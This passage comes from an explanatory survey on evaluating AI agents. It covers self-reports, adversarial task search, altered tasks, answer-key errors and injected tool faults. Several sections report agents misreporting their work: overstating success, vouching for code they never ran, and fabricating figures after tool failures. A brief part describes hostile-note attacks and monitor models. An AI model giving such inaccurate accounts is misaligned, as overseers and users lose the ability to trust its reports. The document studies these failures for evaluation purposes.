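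In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code split its instructions into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment, and every chunk did. On average, sorting out such a claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

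Wang, Qian and colleagues similarly checked the final reports of the coding agents in *AgentSWE*. They counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradicted it, so failing the held-out cases wasn't enough. Of the 40 reports that claimed the work was complete, 9 were unsupported. Qwen3.6 declared a web-research agent complete and said that all its citations could be traced, one round after the judge had given both visible cases 5 points out of 100 and found no matching citations. GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a file without ever having run that version. None of the 21 reports that admitted a partial or complete failure contradicted the records, so an agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success.

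The agents that these coding agents built or extended could also make false claims. In 13 of the 33 runs in which a coding agent successfully extended an existing product, the product reported results that its own logs or stored data contradicted.

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,799 questions about the state of the work on 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts, workarounds and remaining risks. Readers who had only the agents' reports recovered 52.0% of the answers, while readers with the full record recovered 92.7%. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. A supervisor can therefore learn a lot by asking specific questions, but has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

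### What an agent's own checks are good for

Agents should still test their work, because checks can improve it even if they measure it poorly. In a side experiment for *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built a translator for scientific papers and a program that turns documents into slides, three times for each number of visible cases. These are the average scores on four held-out cases:

| Visible cases | Paper translator | Slide maker |
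|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

The first two visible cases made a large difference, but adding two more brought no further gain. The drop for the slide maker is hard to interpret with so few runs.

The same experiment included an instruction for the coding agent to test its own work. Besides using the two visible cases, the agent had to invent at least six varied cases, write down what a correct result must look like before running its product on them, and repair the general cause of any failure. Across all six held-out cases, the translator's average rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between runs. The slide maker's average barely changed, from 29.6 to 31.2, but the standard deviation between runs fell from 12.6 to 4.5, which suggests more consistent results. However, with three runs on each side, a drop this large would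 occur about one time in nine even if the instruction had no effect, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

Visible cases can also reveal faults that would affect any case. In one *AgentSWE* run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was improving an agent that searches the web, and its first version scored zero on all 50 visible questions. The model found that this version's requests lacked the credentials that the original agent had sent, so it restored them and also revised the search strategy. The final version scored 46% on the held-out questions, up from 18% for the original agent.

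Self-written tests can help in the same way, but they can also do harm. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that they can reveal edge cases and help locate faults, but that a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair. If the agent that misread the 30-day rule had happened to write correct code, its test would have failed, and the agent might have changed the code to refuse valid returns.

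The shop's developers can therefore let a coding agent write and run any number of tests, provided that they judge the finished code on cases the agent has never seen. They can also use these held-out cases to check whether the agent's own tests are useful evidence, by comparing how often those tests pass on code that passes the held-out cases and on code that fails them. If the two rates are as close as the 77% and 70% in *FeatureArc*, passing the agent's tests shouldn't count towards accepting the code.

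## How can evaluators find the tasks on which an agent fails?

Held-out cases reveal a weakness only if at least one of them triggers it. A random sample of real tasks will eventually include every kind of failure users meet, but one that happens once in 100,000 tasks can take 300,000 runs to find. Evaluators can find it much sooner by choosing tasks on which they expect the agent to fail. Such a suite is "adversarial" only in how evaluators choose its tasks. Unlike a security test, it doesn't include an attacker who tries to turn the agent against its user.

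### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) studied two kinds of simulated agent, neither of which used a language model. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, while the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. A typical humanoid agent, started from random standing positions, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test of 300,000 episodes, more than the agent had trained for, had a 7% chance of finding no falls.

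Uesato and colleagues began their search with training records, which list each episode's starting position, the version of the agent that was running and whether it fell. Early versions fell often, so the records contain many failures. The researchers trained a small neural network on these records to predict the probability of a fall, given the starting position and the agent version. They then drew 10,000 random starting positions, rated them all with the network, and ran the finished agent only from the position with the highest predicted probability. If the agent stayed upright, they drew another 10,000.

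For the humanoid agent, the search found a fall after about 33 episodes on average. The expected time to find a failure dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. For the driving agent, the search needed about 5 episodes to find a failure, while random testing needed about 1,000.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. The network only has to rank positions correctly by how dangerous they are. If it overestimates every position's risk tenfold, the order stays the same and so does the search. But if training removes the old weaknesses and leaves or creates different ones, the network will rank the wrong positions highest. For the same reason, rerunning the positions that had caused falls during training was less reliable. It typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, and one of the five humanoid agents no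 longer fell from any of those positions but still fell from others.

Some evidence suggests that the assumption partly holds for language-model agents. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) grouped the failures of many agents by cause. Four of the nine pairs of agents that differed only in model version or scaffold shared at least one kind of failure, compared with 26 of 181 less closely related pairs (14%). An older version of an agent is therefore a better guide to its failures than a less closely related agent, but five of the nine closely related pairs shared no kind of failure.

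### Recovering the true failure rate

A search that goes straight to the most dangerous positions shows that the agent can fail, but not how often it does. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the same network differently to estimate the rate. They drew a random position, kept it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted risk, and ran the agent from the positions they kept. This favours dangerous positions but still includes some safe ones. To correct for the favouritism, they weighted each result by how much the selection had over- or under-represented that position:

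weight = probability of the task in use / probability of the task in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed tasks / number of tasks tested

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose the developers of the returns agent can recognise edge cases in a log of real returns, and pick them half the time although they make up only 8% of the log. An edge case then has a weight of 0.08/0.5 = 0.16, and a routine return has a weight of 0.92/0.5 = 1.84. In a test of 200 returns, the agent should fail about 75 of the 100 edge cases and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 37.5%, but the estimate is

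75 × 0.16 / 200 = 6%

which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 200 returns picked at random. A random test would need more than nine times as many returns to be equally precise.

The weights can't correct for tasks that the selection never picks. If the developers recognise gift-card problems but not partial refunds, and draw only from those they recognise, the estimate will leave out every failure on a partial refund. Tasks that the selection picks too rarely also make the estimate unreliable. One failure on a routine return would count more than eleven times as much as a failure on an edge case, so the estimate can look stable until such a failure turns up. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary random test in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures.

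Estimating a failure rate takes far more runs than finding a failure. The weighted method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000.

A related method uses the finished system's failures to guide the choice of tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They ran a model on random versions, then repeatedly shifted the sampling towards the values that appeared in its failures. Finally, they reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The method worked because the failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method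 needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling.

Uesato and colleagues had rejected this approach because their humanoid fell too rarely to provide enough failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues' runs needed less computation and failed at rates of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and they excluded model-problem pairs with too few failures. Their method should suit agent tasks that evaluators can describe with a few settings, such as the payment method, the number of items and the days since delivery, if the agent fails often enough.

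Other recent work applies similar ideas to the many answers a model could give to one prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) takes more samples from half-written answers that seem likely to fail, based on the model's internal state. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling. Neither method searches for the tasks that cause failures, so both would help only after an evaluator had found a task worth studying.

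### Changing one condition of a solved task

Evaluators of language-model agents usually build hard tasks instead of picking them from a fixed set. The simplest way is to take a task an agent can do and change one condition. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) automates this for agents that work by typing commands on a computer. GPT-5.5 solves a task, then examines the record of its work for assumptions behind the solution, such as permission to write to a certain folder. It then breaks an assumption, in this case by making the folder read-only, and writes a new solution that works despite the change. The system keeps the altered task only if the old reference solution now fails, the new one passes, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one fresh attempt without cheating. The instruction and the checker stay the same, and the tested agent isn't told about the change.

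On 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 94.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4-mini on the original tasks (92.7%) but much better on the altered ones (74.7%). The figures probably overstate GPT-5.5's performance, because the system discarded every task that GPT-5.5 never solved.

When Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, the agents recovered 72% of the loss on average. But agents sometimes noticed the change and still didn't adapt. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of their runs, yet GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The weaker agents more often repeated what had already failed.

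*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters what the agent reads: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. Each alteration removes something, adds something irrelevant or inserts an error. The paper applies the resulting twelve kinds of alteration to 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks. In one task about a company takeover, the notes lose a figure that the agent needs for its calculation. The correct answer stays the same, but the agent now has to get the missing figure by asking a simulated user.

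Altering tasks from banking, consulting and law lowered the average success rate of ten models from 70.3% to 55.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the unaltered tasks (88.0%) but scored 47.0% on the altered ones. In the other benchmark, where agents work across many software applications, the average fell from 25.0% to 18.4%, and missing information in the user's request lowered success the most. Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 runs, covering 13 original tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task but had solved the original. The agent rarely questioned the altered material and often passed errors on without checking them.

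### Combining requirements

Some tasks are hard because several easy requirements interact. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on filling gaps in plans such as a weekly course timetable. Each gap has its own limits, such as on the course's price and difficulty, and the whole timetable has limits on total cost and credits. Evaluators make the task harder by adding decoys, which are courses that satisfy the limits for one gap but break a limit for the whole timetable. With 15 gaps, the scores of three Qwen3.5 models fell steadily as the number of decoys rose.

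*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) targets combinations of tool calls that human authors tend to overlook. Its method starts with the sequence of tool calls, whereas people usually think of a story first and then work out which tools the agent will need. A simple statistical model generates thousands of sequences, a language model filters out implausible ones, and a clustering program selects a varied subset. Gemini-3-Flash then writes a customer's story and database records to fit each sequence.

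A further step makes the tasks harder without changing the correct actions. In one airline task, a customer wants to move a delayed flight, add two bags to another booking and receive $50 in compensation. In the easy version, the customer gives the agent both booking numbers. In the hard version, the agent has to find the bookings itself, and the customer has a second, similar flight to the New York area. The customer also insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, claims a higher membership level and demands $150. People compiled a catalogue of such complications by hand, and Gemini-3-Pro chooses from it and writes the details. Each task costs about $2.50 to generate.

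The new airline tasks more than halved Gemini-3-Flash's success rate, from 72% to 34%, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 72% to 64%. These and the earlier results show how much the effect depends on both the agent and the kind of change:

| Source and tasks | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, terminal tasks | GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
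| Xu and colleagues, professional work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 80.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0% | 47.0% |
| Keren and colleagues, airline service | Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 34% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 64% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 15 percentage points in one study and 41 in another, so a developer can't assume that an agent that handles one kind of change will handle another. The airline rows also compare different sets of tasks, not two versions of the same tasks.

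### Letting a model search

A model can also use each failure to decide what to test next. In the system by Huang and colleagues, the search starts from a benchmark task that the agent failed on its first try. A language model builds a new version of the task, runs the agent on it and explains any failure by naming the mistake, where it happened, what triggered it and how to correct it. Suppose an agent calculates the right total from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the report. The proposed trigger is the requirement to deliver a file. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep this trigger and change everything else, such as querying a database and saving the result in a different format. If the agent again stops without saving, that supports the explanation.

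The search found 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and scaffold. In some, the agent planned a tool call but never made it. In others, it handed a customer over to a human and skipped the remaining steps.

The sibling tasks are the most useful part of the system because most of the explanations failed when tested on them. Of the 94 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested on at least three siblings, 48 described a mistake that never recurred, and only 20 described one that recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings. This standard was lenient, since the agent usually had three attempts at each sibling and the mistake had to recur in only one. A developer who finds one spectacular failure should therefore build a few siblings before redesigning the agent.

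People can search in the same way, by watching the agent work, guessing what will confuse it and keeping the tasks it fails. The reading test DROP used this method with an early reading program. Searching by hand takes more time per task, but people can draw on knowledge that the model lacks. An experienced shop assistant, for example, will think to test expired gift cards.

### Five edge cases from one booking

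Suppose an airline's agent reliably handles this request: "Please book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 12 May and pay with my saved Visa." The database has two direct flights with available seats. The 9:00 flight costs €140, plus €40 for a checked bag, and the 11:00 flight costs €160 with a bag included. The checker tests for exactly one new booking, on the 9:00 flight, and a single €140 charge to the customer's Visa.

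| What the evaluator changes | What the checker requires |
|---|---|
| The database gains a €120 flight with a stop in Zurich. | The same booking and charge as before. |
| The customer leaves out the date and gives it only if asked. | The same booking and charge, and neither of them before the agent has learned the date. |
| The customer adds that they will check one bag and want the lowest total price. | One booking on the 11:00 flight with one bag, and a single charge of €160. |
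| The customer booked the 9:00 flight yesterday and has forgotten. The airline's rules tell the agent to ask before booking a duplicate, and this customer will decline. | Only yesterday's booking, no new charge, and a message that mentions the existing booking. |
| The saved Visa expired in April, and the customer has no other way to pay. | No booking, no charge, and a message saying that the card has expired. |

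In the last two cases, an agent that does nothing leaves the database as it should be, so the checker has to read the agent's messages too. Evaluators can catch this gap by running an agent that takes no action and confirming that it fails. They should also write a correct solution for each case and confirm that it passes. Huang and colleagues do both automatically.

These two runs do not catch every faulty task. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks for *ProbeAgent*, the runs exposed 349 faulty candidates, and a separate model that read the task and its checker then rejected another 638. In 565 rounds, this model found a shortcut that would have let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In the third booking case, for example, a checker that looked only for a charge of €160 would accept an agent that booked the 11:00 flight on the wrong day.

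### When is an altered task still the same task?

The first two changes to the booking don't affect the correct outcome, so an agent that now fails has handled the original task less well. The other three require a different outcome, which makes them new tasks. They are legitimate edge cases, but the developers shouldn't report a lower score on them as a loss of robustness on the original task.

Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, propose writing this distinction down as a "contract" that a program can check before the agent runs. The contract lists the facts that define the task, the changes evaluators may make and the outcome that counts as success. An altered task is valid if it is well formed, the change is allowed, the defining facts and the outcome are unchanged, and the agent can still complete it. For a payment task, the contract might protect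 the amount and the payee. An evaluator could then add a confusing note to the invoice or disable one of two approved payment routes, but not change the payee.

Evaluators often check an altered task by replaying a saved solution to the original. Shahriyar and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents in simulated workplaces. They added text to every field that testers can edit in its messaging tasks, and the saved solution failed in 40 of 132 cases. One of those fields also identified a message channel, so the added text changed which channel the task was about. When they protected that field, every saved solution worked again.

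A failed replay doesn't always mean that a task has become invalid. In a separate experiment with 96 small tasks, the contract accepted 64, and the saved solution worked on only 32 of those. On the other 32, it relied on a route that the researchers had disabled or renamed, although an approved alternative was still available. The saved solution also worked on 16 tasks that the contract rejected, because the altered task accepted an extra recipient. Singh and colleagues even require the replay to fail, since this shows that the change affects the old approach. They need the second reference solution to show that the task is still possible.

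Judging by the similarity of the texts also works badly, because adding a long note changes a text more than replacing a name does. Shahriyar and colleagues measured similarity with four language models that turn text into numbers. Depending on the model, a similarity threshold accepted 75% to 100% of the changes that altered the task, such as a new payee, and rejected 24% to 45% of valid tasks with an added hostile note.

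These mistakes can reverse a conclusion. With a similarity limit, a hostile note or similar attack seemed to succeed against the small open model Mistral on all 64 test tasks. On 38 of them, every apparent success came from an alteration that had changed the task itself.

Somebody still has to write the contract, and reasonable people may disagree about what it should require. Shahriyar and colleagues judged one set of 192 altered tasks by three contracts. They accepted 64 tasks under the strictest contract, 80 under one that also allowed a backup route, and 128 under one that didn't consider the recipient.

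A task can be unfair even when its contract shows that it is possible. Suppose an evaluator puts a false rule into the airline's handbook and leaves no sign that it is false. Some sequence of actions still leads to the right booking, but a competent employee would have no reason to take it, so failing the task isn't a sign of brittleness. The evaluator should leave a clue the agent could reasonably find, such as a newer version of the rule in the same folder.

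### How often the failures happen

Critics of adversarial suites can fairly say that finding a failure by search doesn't show how often such failures occur. Importance weighting solves this problem only if the evaluators know how likely each task is in real use. They know this if they draw tasks from a log, as in the example with the returns agent, but not if a language model invents the tasks. Nobody can say, for instance, how often a customer with two New York bookings will demand $150 and insist on a card that isn't on file.

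For invented tasks, evaluators can use the weighted average again, taking the share of each kind of task from usage records. If the airline finds that 2% of customers leave out the date, and the agent mishandles half of the invented requests with no date, the weakness affects about 1% of customers, assuming the invented requests are about as hard as the real ones. Even a rough estimate may be unnecessary for rare but serious failures, because an agent that charges a customer twice needs fixing even if it does so only once a month.

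Luck can also make a weakness look worse than it is, as it does when developers filter training tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and developers build a test suite from the tasks it has just failed. Its starting score on that suite is 0%, but it will score about 90% on a second run. Developers who change the agent between the two runs may credit the whole gain to their change. They should use the first run only to select the tasks, then run both the old and new versions on them again.

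### Faulty answer keys among the failures

An agent that does a task correctly still fails if the answer key is wrong. If 3% of a large pool of tasks have a faulty key, the effect on an ordinary test score is small. But a suite made up only of failed tasks will contain nearly all the faulty ones and few of the others:

share of faulty tasks among the failures = e / (e + (1 − e) × p)

Here e is the share of tasks with a faulty key, and p is the agent's failure rate on sound tasks. The formula assumes the agent always fails when the key is faulty.

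| Failure rate on sound tasks | Faulty tasks in the pool | Faulty tasks among the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 11% |
| 6% | 3% | 34% |
| 1% | 3% | 76% |

The problem therefore grows as agents improve. Keeping only the tasks that several good agents all fail makes it worse, because this keeps the faulty tasks and removes most of the sound ones, which at least one agent usually passes.

Careful validation can keep the share of faulty tasks low. Keren and colleagues have an agent attempt each new task with partial hints about the solution, and discard the task if the agent fails. They tested this check on airline and retail tasks that other researchers had already corrected. It rejected all 8 faulty airline tasks and, judging by the published percentages, about 7 of the 9 faulty retail tasks. It also rejected a quarter of the sound airline tasks and 17% of the sound retail tasks. These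 rejected sound tasks were probably among the harder ones. Keren and colleagues then checked by hand the 15 finished tasks that no agent had solved, and found them all valid. In nine *ProbeAgent* tasks that every tested agent had failed, the reference solution passed, so the tasks were possible, but the checker might still reject other correct solutions.

Evaluators with little time for checking should start with the tasks that the best agents fail, because faulty answer keys are concentrated there. But if they correct only those keys, they will raise the agents' scores and miss the false passes that loopholes in a checker allow. They should also inspect a random sample of passed tasks.

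### Comparing agents on a suite built against one of them

A test suite aimed at one agent's failures puts that agent at a disadvantage in comparisons with others. In an extreme case, two equally good agents each reliably fail a tenth of all tasks, but their failures are unrelated. On a suite of only the tasks that the first agent fails, that agent scores 0% and the second scores 90%.

In practice, hard tasks usually trouble other agents too. Singh and colleagues built their changes around GPT-5.5's solutions, yet across their three test sets, 91% to 99% of all the agents' runs came into contact with the changed part of the environment. At most 2.7% succeeded by a route that avoided it. Keren and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They made 50 tasks in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, harder for Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tested two further models:

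| Agent | Used as a target | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | yes | 84% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 86% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | no | 84% | 54% |

The two targeted models lost 34 and 30 percentage points, and the other two lost 24 and 30. The targeted models may have been at a slight disadvantage, but the difference could be chance, because each model attempted each task only once. Most of the added difficulty clearly carried over to the untargeted models.

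The number of failures a search finds is a poor basis for comparing agents, because each search tests different tasks. Huang and colleagues found 35 groups of failures for GLM-5 and only 6 for its successor GLM-5.2, but they warn that these counts are not a matched comparison. To make one, they ran 15 agents on the same five tasks, with 18 trials each. The failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano. Even this comparison covers only five tasks, which they chose because the agents' results on them differed.

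A team that wants to compare agents can aim an equal number of tasks at each one, combine the tasks into a fixed suite and run every agent on all of it. If the team records which agent each task targets, it can also recalculate each agent's score without the tasks aimed at that agent or closely related ones. A team that wants to improve a single agent doesn't need this precaution, and will find a suite that targets that agent's weaknesses most useful.

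## What does an agent do when a tool fails partway through a task?

Even a routine task can go wrong if one of the agent's tools fails partway through. The returns agent may ask the payment service to refund order 4417 and get an error or no reply. The order database may list only one of the two shirts in the order, with no sign that anything is missing. Ordinary tests rarely include such failures, so evaluators have to cause them on purpose.

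Engineers deliberately caused faults to test computer systems long before language models existed. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites a 1990 article on injecting faults to check how dependable a system is. It also cites chaos engineering, which grew out of Netflix's practice of causing failures in its own live systems to see whether they would cope. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) notes that this tradition measures only recovery, because conventional software has no awareness to measure. An agent writes about what it is doing, so evaluators can also score whether it noticed the fault.

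### Building the test

Evaluators put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer can forward each call unchanged, block it, delay it or alter the reply. Because the layer itself could disturb the agent, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested every task with no layer, with a layer that forwarded every call unchanged, and with a layer that injected faults. It found no significant difference between the first two conditions.

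The next choice is the fault. Kraishan used four:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error saying that the call took too long | Loud |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool is unavailable | Loud |
| Renamed parameter | An error rejecting one of the call's arguments as unknown | Loud |
| Wrong value | A plausible reply with, for example, a number off by 20% to 60% or an item missing from a list | Quiet |

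Evaluators also choose when the fault occurs. Kraishan aimed for the middle of each task but found it by counting the user's messages rather than the agent's calls. The typical fault therefore occurred at the third step, although a typical reference solution had seven calls.

What an agent should do when a tool fails depends on how long the fault lasts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), each retry after a timeout had a 50% chance of success, so an agent that retried three times would succeed 87.5% of the time. Permission denials were permanent, so the agent had to find another way to get the data or report that it couldn't.

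Evaluators then need to confirm that the fault fired. A missing tool has no effect on an agent that never calls it, and in Kraishan's experiment this fault fired in only 71% of the trials meant to include it. Kraishan excluded the trials where a fault didn't fire, which is reasonable but means the agents' choices partly determined which trials counted. Kaynar and colleagues kept all their runs, including 118 out of 2,100 in which the fault never fired. In another 84 runs, their truncation fault fired but changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. Their figures probably understate the damage from truncated data as a result.

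Finally, evaluators compare the faulted runs with fault-free ones and score detection, replanning and recovery separately. The returns agent has detected the fault if it writes that the payment service isn't responding. It has changed its plan if it then looks up the refund's status instead of resending the request. It has recovered if the customer ends up with exactly one refund. A single success rate would not distinguish an agent that never noticed the fault from one that noticed it but found no way around it, and these agents need different fixes.

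*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) makes the comparison more controlled by recording every tool reply in a fault-free run, then running the agent again and replaying those replies with one changed. Any call that isn't in the recording goes to the live tool. A developer can add a possible fix and repeat the same fault to see whether the problem goes away.

### Errors and wrong values

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks in areas including file systems, share trading and travel booking. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, one from each family with extended reasoning and one without. None is among the newest models. After each faulty tool reply, a language model judged from what the agent wrote next whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. The judging model wasn't told whether there had been a fault.

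| Reply from the tool | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct reply | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents detected the three loud faults at rates within a percentage point of one another, although the faults call for different responses. Agents seem to react to the error message itself and are much less likely to check whether an ordinary-looking reply makes sense.

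The last row of the table is important because some of the apparent detections must be false alarms. If agents are just as prone to false alarms when there is a fault, then

share of faults really caught = (share reported − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

This gives about 88% for loud faults and 44% for quiet ones, so the agents would have missed more than half of the wrong values.

The judging model agreed with a person on 86% of the trials both labelled. It could miss cases where an agent noticed a problem but didn't mention it. This may affect another of Kraishan's findings, that models with extended reasoning noticed faults less often than their counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. The models with extended reasoning may have noticed some problems in their private reasoning and left them out of their messages. They also changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points,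 but recovered about equally often.

Kraishan tried to improve detection in the two Claude models by telling the agent to check after every call whether the result was what it expected. The share of wrong values detected went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Mazumder and Lia found the same weakness with other tasks. They gave five agents, based on older models such as GPT-4.1 mini, 120 scenarios with one fault each. The best agent passed 105 and the worst 77. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios with broken tools and 92% of those with a security attack, but only 47.5% of those with bad data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, clearly labelled with its year. Three of the five agents reported it as current. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and present this result as a hypothesis, but it is consistent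 with Kraishan's.

An automatic retry raised the weakest agent's score on timeout scenarios from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. None of the fixes tested helped much with stale data, where the agent stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10. Retrying doesn't help when the tool returns the same outdated figure.

### Recovery compared with fault-free runs

Kraishan counts an agent as recovered if the environment ends in exactly the same state as in a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. This avoids attributing a failure to the fault when the model can't do the task anyway. But the models' behavior is partly random, and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

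| Fault | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Agents were counted as failing to recover in 40% of the runs with timeouts, but by the same measure they would have failed in 37% of the fault-free runs. The timeouts therefore account for less than four points of that 40%, and even that difference could be chance. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. With such a noisy baseline, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the other faults.

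The baseline also differs between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning reached the same state twice in 84.4% of cases, while three of the other models did so in 41.7%. A recovery rate of 60% would be below the baseline for Haiku but above it for those three, so evaluators should compare each model with its own fault-free runs.

The good result for wrong values is misleading for another reason. These faults changed what the agent read but not the environment. If the agent looks up a customer's balance, gets the wrong amount and passes it on, the database is still correct at the end, so the agent counts as recovered. A test of quiet faults therefore also needs to check the agent's answers.

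This measure also hides any benefit of noticing a fault. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. But they nearly always noticed a missing tool, which was hard to recover from, and often failed to notice a wrong value, which this measure doesn't penalize. When Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it did recover more often. The link weakened when Kraishan also took the model into account, so part of it may exist only because some models are better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

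The agents also took more steps after a fault, about half a step more after a timeout or a wrong value, 1.5 more after losing a tool and 1.9 more after a parameter was renamed. They called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but they usually varied the request. Fewer than 2% of trials contained three identical calls in a row.

### Confident wrong answers

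Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents tell the user after a fault. They built 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, each with an alternative route to the answer. A language model compared each final answer with the correct one and sorted it into one of three groups. Two of these groups were "fabricated" answers, which state a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and "honest failures", which report that the data is unavailable or give no result.

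| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A developer who looked only at the success rates would think the two models were about equally good.

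The type of fault mattered even more than the model. Truncated data led to fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs, while refused permissions led to fabricated answers in 15.3% and honest failures in 78.1%. In one case of truncated data, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this, since the agent correctly added the rows it received but didn't notice that half were missing.

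These faults affected different tasks and tools, so Kaynar and colleagues also varied the reply to the same call. A misleading partial result led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty one in about 20%, and an explicit refusal in 16.0%. This is better evidence that the content of the reply affects how often fabrication occurs.

Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times made up answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because agents tend to retry when a tool refuses access, and refusals seldom lead to fabrication anyway. But repeated failures can't explain the errors with incomplete data, because the agent repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data.

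Kaynar and colleagues tried several changes to the agents:

| Version of the agent | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, truncated data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| With an instruction to report missing data and never invent values | 13.7% | 40% |
| With a second model as monitor | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Without written reasoning | 25.6% | 52% |

The instruction helped when a tool returned an error but not when data was incomplete. Without a sign that its data is incomplete, an agent has no indication that it is inventing anything.

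The monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. It gave advice after an error, and a program checked whether the figures in the final answer appeared in the tools' replies or followed from them. The share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, though some of this gain may come simply from a stronger model's advice. Truncated data produces no error, so the monitor did not intervene in 224 of the 324 runs with that fault. The program could not detect the fault either, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received. A better check would use information from outside the reply, such as the table's row count in the database.

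Removing written reasoning made fabrication more common, while Kraishan found that reasoning models notice less. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Kraishan told all the models to work step by step, so even the versions without extended reasoning could write out their reasoning. The two experiments compare different things, and neither settles whether longer reasoning helps.

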